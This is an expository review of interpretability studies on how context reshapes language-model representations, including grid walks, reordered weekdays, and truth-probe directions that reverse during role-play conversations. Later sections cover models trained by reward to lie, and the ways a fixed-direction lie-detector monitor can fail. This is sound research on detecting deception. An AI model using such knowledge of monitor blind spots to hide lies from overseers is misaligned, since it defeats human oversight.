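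Grindrod argues that transformers combine the core meaning with the continuous space. The input embedding of "book" serves as the core, and attention can turn it into any of an unlimited number of points without using a list of senses. Attention also modifies words that nobody would call ambiguous. This fits contextualism, the philosophical view that any word's contribution can vary with the occasion. For example, "The leaves are green" may be true of brown leaves painted green for one purpose and false for another.

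The account oddly implies that the unrelated senses of a homonym share a core meaning, since they also start from a single vector. In BERT, an older transformer, the nearest neighbours of the input embedding for "rock" include "stone" and "cliff" but also "pop" and "punk", and these two groups have no obvious core meaning in common. Grindrod suggests that the vector may record that the word is ambiguous. Classifiers can detect ambiguity in older word vectors, but it is unclear whether they can do so in a transformer's input embeddings.

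Grindrod assumes that a transformer's vectors represent meanings, and leaves out the MLP layers. Once attention has mixed "river" into the state at "bank", an MLP could add what the model learned about riverbanks in training, which would be much like selecting a stored sense. The design of transformers therefore allows both selecting a sense and building one from context.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared the hidden states of an ambiguous word in two sentences that called for different senses, using three models with between 117 million and 32 billion parameters. The states differed most in the middle layers and then became more alike, while the next-word predictions differed most in the final layers. Patching late states from one sentence into the other still changed the output.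 Two late-layer states can therefore have a high cosine similarity and still differ in ways that affect the output. The pattern was the same for homonyms and for words with related senses, such as "mouse", as one would expect from Grindrod's account.

Some of the test sentences weaken this evidence. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the clue "river" comes too late to affect the state at "bank", so any difference between that state and the state at "bank" in another sentence must have some other source.

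When the context doesn't show which sense of a word is meant, models tend to default to the more common one. "May" can express permission or possibility, and "must" has a similar pair of senses. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) reports tests of seven models on these two words. Without helpful context, the models' preferences matched the estimated frequency of each sense in their training text. With helpful context, the larger models overrode that bias, while smaller models trained on less text didn't reliably distinguish the senses.

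### Walking around a grid of words

A prompt can also give words relations that they don't have in any of their ordinary senses. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math" at random on a four-by-four grid. (This is Core Francisco Park's group, not the one that proposed the causal inner product.) They started at one word and repeatedly moved to a random neighbour, recording each word. They gave Llama 3.1 8B this sequence without describing the grid and had it predict the next word, counting any neighbour of the current word as correct.

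The researchers averaged each word's hidden states over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the first two principal components, the two directions in which the averages varied most. After enough steps, the plot looked like the grid. The same happened with rings and honeycomb patterns. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as expected for two fruits, but nearly opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

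They measured the change with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

energy = sum, over all pairs of neighbours, of (distance between their states)²

Suppose the words apple, car, bird and water form a line in that order, and each word's state is a single number. If the states are 0, 3, 1 and 4, the squared distances between neighbours are 9, 4 and 9, and the energy is their sum, 22. If the context moves the states to 0, 1, 2 and 3, the energy falls to 3. Giving all four words the same state would bring it to 0, but then the model couldn't tell them apart. One remedy is to divide the energy by the sum of squared distances over all six pairs. That sum is 40 before the change and 20 after it, so the ratio falls from 0.55 to 0.15.

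In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model works out the structure first and then uses it. They also tested this by moving the current word's state to another word's position along the first two components, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word in 61% of cases, compared with 20% without the move. Moving the state along three components raised this to 77%. The plotted positions therefore affect the predictions but don't fully determine them.

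The result was different when the words already had a strong order. The researchers arranged the seven days of the week in a new ring by linking days that aren't normally next to each other. The usual circle of days stayed in the first two components, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new ring, even though it wasn't the most prominent arrangement in the hidden states.

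### A by-product of copying

Andy Arditi argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) that the task doesn't require a map of the grid. Neighbouring words in the sequence are always neighbours on the grid, so a model that repeats whatever followed "apple" before will always be right. Token induction heads do this copying with the help of previous-token heads, which add information about the previous token to each state.

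Arditi repeated the grid experiment with either induction heads or previous-token heads disabled. The model normally put about 90% of its probability on valid neighbours. This fell to about 40% without the 32 strongest induction heads and to about 30% without the 32 strongest previous-token heads. Disabling 32 other heads, chosen at random, left it at about 85%. The grid shape remained when the induction heads were disabled but disappeared when the previous-token heads were.

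This suggests how the shape could arise without serving any purpose. If each word's state takes in some of the word before it, then on average it takes in some of all its neighbours. Put four words A, B, C and D on a ring, and give them vectors of length one at right angles to each other, so that every pair has a squared distance of 2. Then add to each vector the average of its two neighbours:

A becomes (1, ½, 0, ½)

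B becomes (½, 1, ½, 0)

C becomes (0, ½, 1, ½)

The squared distance between the neighbours A and B is now 1, while the distance between A and C, on opposite sides, hasn't changed. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a single round of mixing produced a recognisable grid. Low energy is therefore weak evidence for Park and colleagues' proposal that the model searches for the right structure. But Arditi acknowledges that mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, when previous-token heads are active from the first ones.

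Later layers might use the shape even if it began as a by-product. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), Jack Ransome deleted three directions that contained most of the grid pattern. The probability on valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions had no such effect. Disabling the 32 strongest copying heads lowered it to 28%, and combining the two interventions lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is part of how the copying heads work. The deleted directions could also matter because they help identify the current word, which copying requires whether or not it uses the grid.

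Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks over a grid with walks over a ring. When both used the same 16 words in equal parts, plots of Llama's hidden states showed the grid and the ring in two perpendicular sets of directions. The researchers argue that copying alone would have produced one blended shape. Adding the average difference between grid states and ring states moved predictions about 45% of the way from the ring to the grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. They conclude that the model both copies and represents the whole structure at the same time. However, the normalised energy for the ring rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the ring became visible in the plots, which fits their conclusion poorly because the energy should have fallen.

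### Structure that the model encodes but does not use

A map of a grid would be useful for more than predicting the next word. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation inert if researchers can read it from the hidden states but it does not affect the model's response. The study tested three Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 13B, using walks over grids and random pairs of neighbours from lines of words.

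One experiment changed only where the walk appeared. When the walk formed the start of the model's own reply, the model could continue it and reliably chose a valid neighbour. When the walk was in the user's message, a few formatting tokens separated its last word from the answer, and the models struggled to choose a valid neighbour. The states were arranged equally well during the walk in both versions, so a worse representation can't explain the difference.

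In another experiment, the model had to apply a rule to a new word instead of just naming a neighbour. After the walk, the prompt gave several examples of the rule, such as matching each word with the word two places below it. Accuracy was about 40% on the four-by-four grid, and most other results were worse. Even 40% is modest for rules that go one step down, since guessing among the observed neighbours would be right 33% of the time.

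To test whether the models failed because they didn't understand the rule, Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially, to more than 75% for some models on the smaller grid, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. They also compared the states of the same words during the walk and in the examples that followed. The grid was less clear in the examples, which suggests that the model didn't carry the arrangement over to them, where it was needed.

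Researchers also gave the rule task to four leading reasoning models of 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids. When the coordinates were stated, the two Gemini models got nearly everything right. Models released since then may do better. The researchers could not examine the four models' hidden states, so the results show only that the models had trouble turning a walk into a usable map, not whether they contained a map they didn't use.

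### Weekdays in an order set by a rule

In *Context is King*, David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, gave models a rule instead of examples. They told the models that the calendar had been redefined, listed the days in a scrambled order, and said that the normal order didn't apply. They then asked questions such as which day is two steps after Monday. They took the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, from a layer about three quarters of the way through the network. For each day, they averaged these states over many questions about that day and subtracted the mean of all seven averages.

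They scored the arrangement by comparing the distances between these averages with distances around a ring. In a ring of N items, the distance between positions i and j is

the smaller of |i − j| and N − |i − j|

If the rule begins "Wednesday, Monday", those two days are one step apart on the stated ring but two steps apart on the natural one. The score is a rank correlation, so it is 1 if both lists of distances rank the pairs in the same order, and around 0 if the lists are unrelated.

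In Gemma 4 31B, the score was +0.87 for the stated order and −0.03 for the natural one. For scrambled months, the scores were +0.81 and +0.05. The stated order also scored higher when the prompt only mentioned a day or asked for a short story, but the gap was about 0.5 instead of 0.9. Part of the effect therefore depends on the prompt asking about the order.

A rule could also replace the ring with another shape. When the prompt arranged the weekdays as parents and children in a hierarchy, the ring disappeared and the days grouped by level, with a score of +0.67 in Gemma 31B. Relabelling the points of a stored circle could not produce this. Hierarchies of ordinary nouns such as "river" and "chair", which have no usual order, also produced levels. The arrangement is a tree only in a loose sense, since parents and children were the pairs farthest apart. David and Fomin don't claim that the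 states reproduce the branches faithfully.

To test whether the model uses the new order, they replaced the hidden state at the day named in the question with the state for another day in the same prompt. For example, they might replace Monday's state with Thursday's. Gemma 31B then always named the day after the inserted one, following the stated order if the prompt had a rule and the natural order if it didn't.

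| Model | Score for stated order | Score for natural order | Patched answers that fit the stated order | Patched answers that fit the natural order, without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E2B | +0.60 | −0.06 | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma E4B | +0.72 | +0.06 | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma 12B | +0.81 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 31B | +0.87 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 4B | +0.31 | +0.24 | 73% | 100% |
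| Qwen 9B | +0.10 | +0.44 | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen 27B | +0.67 | −0.01 | 100% | 100% |

The patching figures are for weekdays, at the layer where each patch worked best. They show that the model reads the day from the patched state and answers by the order in the prompt, but not that the ring-shaped arrangement produces the answer. David and Fomin accept that they haven't identified which directions carry the effect. They call the process "a computation, not a lookup", and the results do rule out a fixed table learned in training, since the same patch leads to different answers in different prompts. But the model could still find Thursday in the prompt's list and copy the day after it, much as Arditi's copying heads would. David and Fomin patched whole states rather than individual heads, so they can't tell whether the model computes the answer or copies it this way.

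The errors fit this reading. Gemma 31B was always right about the next day in the new order, but its accuracy on questions spanning one to six steps was 57% when it had to answer immediately. Its accuracy reached 100% when the prompt had it write out each step, which turns a long question into a series of questions about the next day.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments on weekdays and grids differ in how the prompt conveys the structure, which tokens the researchers read, how large the models are, and what the models have to do.

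**Rule or examples.** Lepori and colleagues found that the same models were much more accurate on the same task when the prompt stated the grid than when they had to infer it from a walk. The experiment didn't measure whether stating the grid also changes the hidden states more than a walk does. David and Fomin suggest that the new order dominated in their experiment, and not in that of Park and colleagues, partly because they used a rule. They didn't try the same scrambled weekdays as a walk, so this explanation of the geometry is still a conjecture. A rule is also not enough in every model. Llama 3.1 8B, the main model that Park and colleagues studied, scored only 0.08 for the stated order of weekdays even with the rule.

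David and Fomin examined Gemma 31B's internal states at several tokens in the same prompts. At the name of the day, the states still followed the natural order of the week, but by the end of the sentence they followed the order stated in the prompt. A single prompt can thus support opposite conclusions about the geometry, depending on which token researchers examine. A model can also keep its usual representation of Monday and still answer according to an invented calendar.

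Park and colleagues read the states at the names of the days, where one would expect the natural order to persist. This may not explain the disagreement, because the two cases aren't quite alike. In a list of neighbouring words, the name of a day is often also the last token before the model has to predict a neighbour, so its state has to both represent the day and support the prediction. Nobody has separated these two roles in that experiment.

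In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) gave models short lists of facts, such as that Alice eats an apple and Bob eats a pear, followed by a question about one of them. The states at the last token of the question grouped by the position of the relevant fact in the list, not by the person in the question. Zhou averaged the difference in state between questions about one position and questions about another, then added it to the state for a new list with different names and foods. In lists of four facts, Qwen2.5 7B then answered from the intended position 84% of the time, compared with 54% for a Gemma model and 36% for a Llama model. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked.

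The state at the last token may therefore represent a place in the prompt rather than a new relation between concepts. This could explain part of the ring in David and Fomin's results, since their rule listed the days in order, but probably not all of it. The first and last days were at opposite ends of the list, yet they were only 1.1 times as far apart as typical neighbours when the prompt included a statement that the last day leads back to the first. Without that statement, the ratio was 2.1. Mentioning the two days together without saying that one follows the other didn't bring them closer.

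For rules, David and Fomin tested the effect of model size directly by comparing models within a family. Gemma's score for the stated order rose steadily with size, and even the smallest Gemma model had a rough version of the new ring. Qwen was less regular. Its 9B model adopted the stated order of months but kept the natural order of weekdays. The models differed more clearly in patching. Only Gemma 12B, Gemma 31B and Qwen 27B gave the right answers both with and without the rule, and the patch worked cleanly deep in the network only in these three models.

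Model size is a less convincing explanation for the walks. Park and colleagues used models with at most 9 billion parameters, so the new ring of weekdays might dominate in a larger one. But Lepori and colleagues found that even a model with 27 billion parameters struggled to use what it had inferred from a walk.

Both groups that varied the task found that performance depended on it. In Lepori and colleagues' experiments, models could continue a walk but not answer a little later or apply a rule about distant words. In David and Fomin's, large models could name the next day but often not the day several steps ahead. Copying from the prompt would succeed at the easier tasks in both cases and fail at the harder ones, so it is a good candidate for explaining both results. However, only Arditi and Ransome tested this explanation by disabling the attention heads involved, and only for walks. Hosseini,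 Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, also found that the effect of context depends on the task. In Gemma 2 models, the path of the hidden states became straighter in ordinary text and in grid walks, but not consistently when the prompt contained worked examples or questions. They doubt that models use one mechanism for every kind of context.

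The measures differ too. Park and colleagues looked for a ring in particular pairs of components, while David and Fomin compared distances across the whole space. A new ring confined to the third and fourth components could control the model's answers and still score low on David and Fomin's measure, because the natural ring would dominate the distances. To settle the disagreement about weekdays, researchers would have to give one large model the same scrambled order both as a walk and as a rule, and apply both measures to the same tokens.

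## When a direction changes its meaning during a conversation

The experiments on calendars and grids changed how a model arranges several concepts relative to one another. Researchers often want just the reading of a hidden state along one fixed direction, such as a direction for whether a statement is true. That reading is useful only if the direction means the same thing at the end of a conversation as at the start. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B, and found that the readings reversed on some topics.

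### Fitting a direction for factuality

The researchers started with general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. A language model wrote the questions, then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became true. This made "yes" right about as often as "no", so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the word "yes". They completed every question with both answers, recorded the hidden state at the answer token, and trained a probe on 90% of the questions to separate right answers from wrong ones. Because they supplied the answers, they could see how the model represents an answer it would never give.

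The probe gives each answer a score, w · h + b, which is positive on the factual side. Lampinen and colleagues summarise the scores by a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

Suppose the only question is whether opening a chakra can cure an infection. Before a conversation, "no" scores 3 and "yes" scores −2, so the margin is 3 − (−2) = 5. Afterwards, "no" scores −4 and "yes" scores −3, so the margin is −4 − (−3) = −1, and the direction ranks the wrong answer above the right one. Both answers are now on the non-factual side, so a monitor that rejects every answer with a negative score would reject both. The margin doesn't measure any shift the two scores share, because the subtraction cancels it out. Some shared shift also occurred in one of the real conversations.

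### Opposite day

The simplest test used a prompt with three exchanges. In the first, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. In the next two, the model answers questions wrongly, for example by claiming that the Earth is larger than the sun. After the announcement alone, right and wrong answers to new questions were much less separated along the direction. After the two wrong answers, the margin between them was negative, meaning their order had reversed. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way on questions about right and wrong conduct, also reversed. Both reversals appeared in Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

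The probe may have produced this result because it learned which answer the model should give rather than which answer is true. The two are the same when the prompt contains no other text. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted the direction again, adding opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set but still labelling the answers by the facts. They used this more robust direction in the main conversation experiments.

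### Consciousness and chakras

One conversation, taken from earlier published work, was about whether the model is conscious. The other was a role play about the spiritual power of chakras, in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed each one as though it had. After each turn, they measured the margin for general questions and for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). They count "no" as the factual answer to the qualia question, which is open to dispute, but the chakra questions have clearer answers.

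The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions on the topic became negative in both conversations. The model's own answers changed similarly.

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% right | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
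| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

General facts may appear stable partly because of how the researchers chose the layer. One of their criteria was how well the direction still separated general questions after these same conversations. But they also looked at other layers, and in all of them the direction separated general questions better than questions on the topic.

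Variations on the conversation help to show what causes the reversal. A live conversation in which Gemma replied to the same scripted user messages had a similar effect, so the reversal doesn't depend on who wrote the replies. When two copies of a model debated whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The topic alone isn't enough to cause the reversal, because a story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved the margin much less than the conversation did. The margin hardly moved when the user asked for a science fiction story and the reply told one about a civilisation inside the sun.

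A change of role can also undo part of the reversal. The researchers added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user says the model has been under evaluation, and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions rose substantially but didn't become positive. The margin for general facts unexpectedly fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly.

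Larger models changed more. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, perhaps because it uses context less.

### Steering before and after a conversation

Steering vectors can have the opposite of their intended effect even when the context stays fixed, and Lampinen and colleagues found that the same vector can also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. At the token before the answer, they fitted a direction that predicted whether the answer would be "yes". Adding it pushed the model towards "yes" on chakra questions when the prompt was empty, but towards "no" after the chakras conversation. On consciousness questions, it had much the same effect before and after the conversation, so steering that works in one long context may not work in another.

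This is a different direction from the one for factuality, and they read it at a different token, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the factuality direction when it answers. They say there is no straightforward way to test whether it does, because they read the states after the answer.

### What might have moved

The reversals have at least three possible explanations. The model may have come to represent false claims about chakras as true. The direction may always have represented what the current role would say, rather than factuality. Or the probe may have failed because a long, strange conversation is unlike the examples it was trained on.

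The probe probably hasn't failed completely, since the direction still works for general facts in the same conversations. A probe that had stopped tracking the topic would also tend to give margins near zero, not clearly negative ones. But some probes do fail this way. Lampinen and colleagues tried an older method, Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a truth direction without labelled answers. After a conversation, the directions it found often did worse than chance even on general facts.

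In the debate, the readings changed with each speaker, which doesn't fit well with a lasting change in what the model treats as true. Lampinen and colleagues favour role play as the explanation. They had fitted the direction to withstand opposite day, but this doesn't rule out role play, because the opposite-day examples separate the truth from what a character says, not from what a character believes. A speaker on opposite day knows that the sun is larger than the Earth and says otherwise, whereas a speaker who preaches the power of chakras is presumably sincere. A direction for "true according to the current speaker" would therefore pass the opposite-day test and still reverse in the chakras conversation. It would also explain why stories had so little effect, since an author doesn't assert the events of a story as facts.

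*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a controlled game to show how easily the truth and the required answer can be confused. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the required answer are the same with an ally, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other, but they are opposites with a rival. If a probe is right about the true bit in, say, 80% of comparisons between rival trials, it must be right about the required answer in the other 20%.

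Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reward until it lied to the rival in every test. A probe fitted only on ally trials then ranked the rival trials by the true bit almost exactly backwards, scoring 0.006, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the low score doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Because the prompt states the bit, the second probe may be reading a stored copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, and the probe stayed at chance until after layer 16, then rose to 1.000. That is evidence against simple copying, although the model in that version lied and told the truth less reliably.

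Reversed readings therefore don't show that a model has lost the facts. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, give more direct evidence that a model can keep the facts while playing a role. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, such as Charles Darwin in 1882, and applied truth probes to false statements that the character would have believed, for example that light waves travel through an ether. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. A system prompt was enough to make the model answer every identity question in character. The prompt lowered the scores of both these statements and falsehoods the character would have rejected. The scores of the statements the character would have believed fell less, but they didn't move into the true region. Training the model on 300 answers in character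 raised the scores of those statements by only 0.05.

Other kinds of training raised the scores more. Open Character Training, which trains a model on a written account of a character's outlook, raised them by 0.124. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on harmful material such as bad medical advice makes a model behave badly much more generally, caused the largest shift, raising the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. The models' behaviour broadly agreed with the probes. When challenged, the models trained on answers in character defended their characters' false beliefs 14% of the time, compared with 62% after Open Character Training.

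These results seem to conflict with the reversals in the chakras conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly placed the statements in the user's message, but they report similar results for statements in the model's own turn, so the difference in speaker can't fully explain the conflict. They also used plain statements instead of answers to questions, and prompts that describe a character instead of long conversations in which the character has already argued for the claims. Nobody has tried their probes on the chakras conversation.

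One could test this directly by fitting a probe on correctly labelled answers from several role plays and applying it to a new one. If the probe still picked out the true answers about chakras, the model would still represent which answers are true, and the earlier direction would have been the wrong one to read. If such probes repeatedly failed, it would become more plausible that the model's representation of the facts had itself changed. Some drift may have nothing to do with roles. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even context with no bearing on a sentence's truth noticeably shifts the sentence's position along truth directions.

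### Directions that turn from layer to layer

A direction can also change within a single run of the model. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama 3.1 8B to answer honestly or to lie about the same statements. At each layer, they computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, separately for each instruction. Once true and false statements had separated, the two directions were nearly parallel. From about layer 9 of 32, the angle between them widened until they pointed in nearly opposite directions.

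Suppose the direction from false to true is always (1, 0) under honest instructions, but under instructions to lie it is (1, 0) in an early layer, (0, 1) in a middle layer and (−1, 0) in a late layer. Under instructions to lie, a probe that reads only the first number works in the early layer, gives no information in the middle layer and mistakes true statements for false ones and vice versa in the late layer. A new probe trained in each layer under those instructions could still separate true from false statements in all three.

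The direction turned in the same way when the model agreed with a user's mistaken opinion and when it had to describe left and right from another person's point of view, so the turning is not specific to deception. The direction did not clearly turn when the model was wrong because it didn't know the answer. Yang and colleagues also patched the average output of a few attention heads from the lying runs into honest ones. This made the model answer more as it does when lying and also turned the direction, while patching random heads did almost nothing. They conclude that the lie and the turning have a common cause, not that the turning produces the lie.

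In these experiments, the model seems to retrieve the fact first and then convert it into the answer that the prompt requires. Jayabahu found a similar order in the game, where the probe fitted on ally trials read the true bit correctly in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones. But in the conversations, the reversal appeared as soon as factuality could be read, about a third of the way through the network. The studies used different models, prompts and kinds of question, and it is unclear why their results differ.

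### Directions that depend on the task

The choice of layer matters even when the model isn't told to lie. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes classified almost all new sentences of the same kind correctly. Between layers 4 and 10, they almost always misclassified sentences with "not", and they handled both kinds only in the middle layers. Directions for the truth of arithmetic, or of statements that require counting through a list of cities, emerged in later layers.

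Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55, close to chance, on two other tests. In one, the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user. In the other, the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the request and counted as a lie. On this second test, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for what the prompt requires should score near 1, so the probes fit neither description.

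When the researchers trained a probe on all the domains together, it did well on all of them, which they take as evidence for a general truth direction. But the probe had to classify true statements as lies to succeed on the dishonest-person test, so it can't be detecting literal truth alone. The general direction was worse for steering than specialised ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, specialised directions on average made correct answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while the general direction made them slightly less likely.

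### Features that take time into account

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, because a feature's label is supposed to fit wherever the feature is active. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace part of the difficulty to the training objective, which adds up a separate penalty for each token. In the language of probability, this amounts to assuming

P(features at all tokens) = P(features at token 1) × P(features at token 2) × …

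so the features active at one token tell nothing about those at the next. Real text isn't like this. In the models they studied, the states of the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variation in the current one. The states also became more complex as the text went on, while a standard autoencoder assumes that about as many features are needed at the end of a text as at the start.

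Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each state into two parts:

state = part predictable from earlier tokens + new part

An attention step computes the predictable part of a state as a mixture of earlier information, and a standard sparse autoencoder describes the rest. If the state is (5, 1) and the part predicted from earlier text is (5, 0), only (0, 1) is new. On Gemma 2 2B's states for stories, the method's reconstructions accounted for 73% of the variation, compared with 72% for the best standard autoencoder. The predictable part followed the events of a story and separated the user's words from the assistant's in conversations. It also recovered the grid from walks over words, but editing the predictable part changed the model's predictions as intended for only four of nine words.

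A method that tracks who is speaking could be useful if the meaning of a factuality direction depends on the speaker. Lubana and colleagues haven't tested it on conversations where factuality reverses. They describe the method as an example to improve on, since it still assumes the new parts are independent of one another, and it worked less well on a late layer of a Llama model.

### Monitors that read a fixed direction

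A simple lie detector would read the factuality direction at each answer and interrupt the conversation when the score was low. After the chakras conversation, it would tend to let false claims about chakras pass and interrupt at true ones. To find this fault, testers have to ask questions on the topic of the conversation and know the right answers. Questions about basic science wouldn't reveal it, even if asked during the conversation, because the direction still works on those.

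Jayabahu recommends fitting truth probes on lies as well as honest answers. This requires labelled examples of lies, which an operator may not have if the model has never been caught lying. Including lies also may not be enough, since the direction fitted on opposite-day examples still reversed in the conversations. Ying and colleagues advise training on the widest possible range of cases and warn that a new kind of deception may still go undetected.

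Fitting a new probe for each situation creates a different problem, because the probe may change when the model's representation hasn't. Jayabahu compared 14 system prompts for one Llama model. A single fixed probe, fitted on another prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on lies. Probes fitted separately for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000, which made the prompt's effect look much larger. For one of the prompts, both probes were perfect on honest answers, but on the same lies the separately fitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. A fixed probe can also do worse. One fitted where the prompt stated the secret bit fell to 0.282 where the model had to work the bit out, while probes fitted on that task reached 1.000.

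A monitor could also follow the state through all the layers instead of reading it at one. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these paths, and it distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie with 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 33%. Accuracy fell to 77% on instructions the classifier hadn't seen, and to 68% when the model had a motive to lie, such as a salesperson's commission, but no instruction to do so.

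Monitors may also need new probes after a model is trained further. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A probe fitted to each version separated reasoning questions from factual ones perfectly, but the average cosine between the old and new probe directions was only 0.445. Testing only the new probe would not reveal this shift, and a monitor still using the old probe would be reading an outdated direction.
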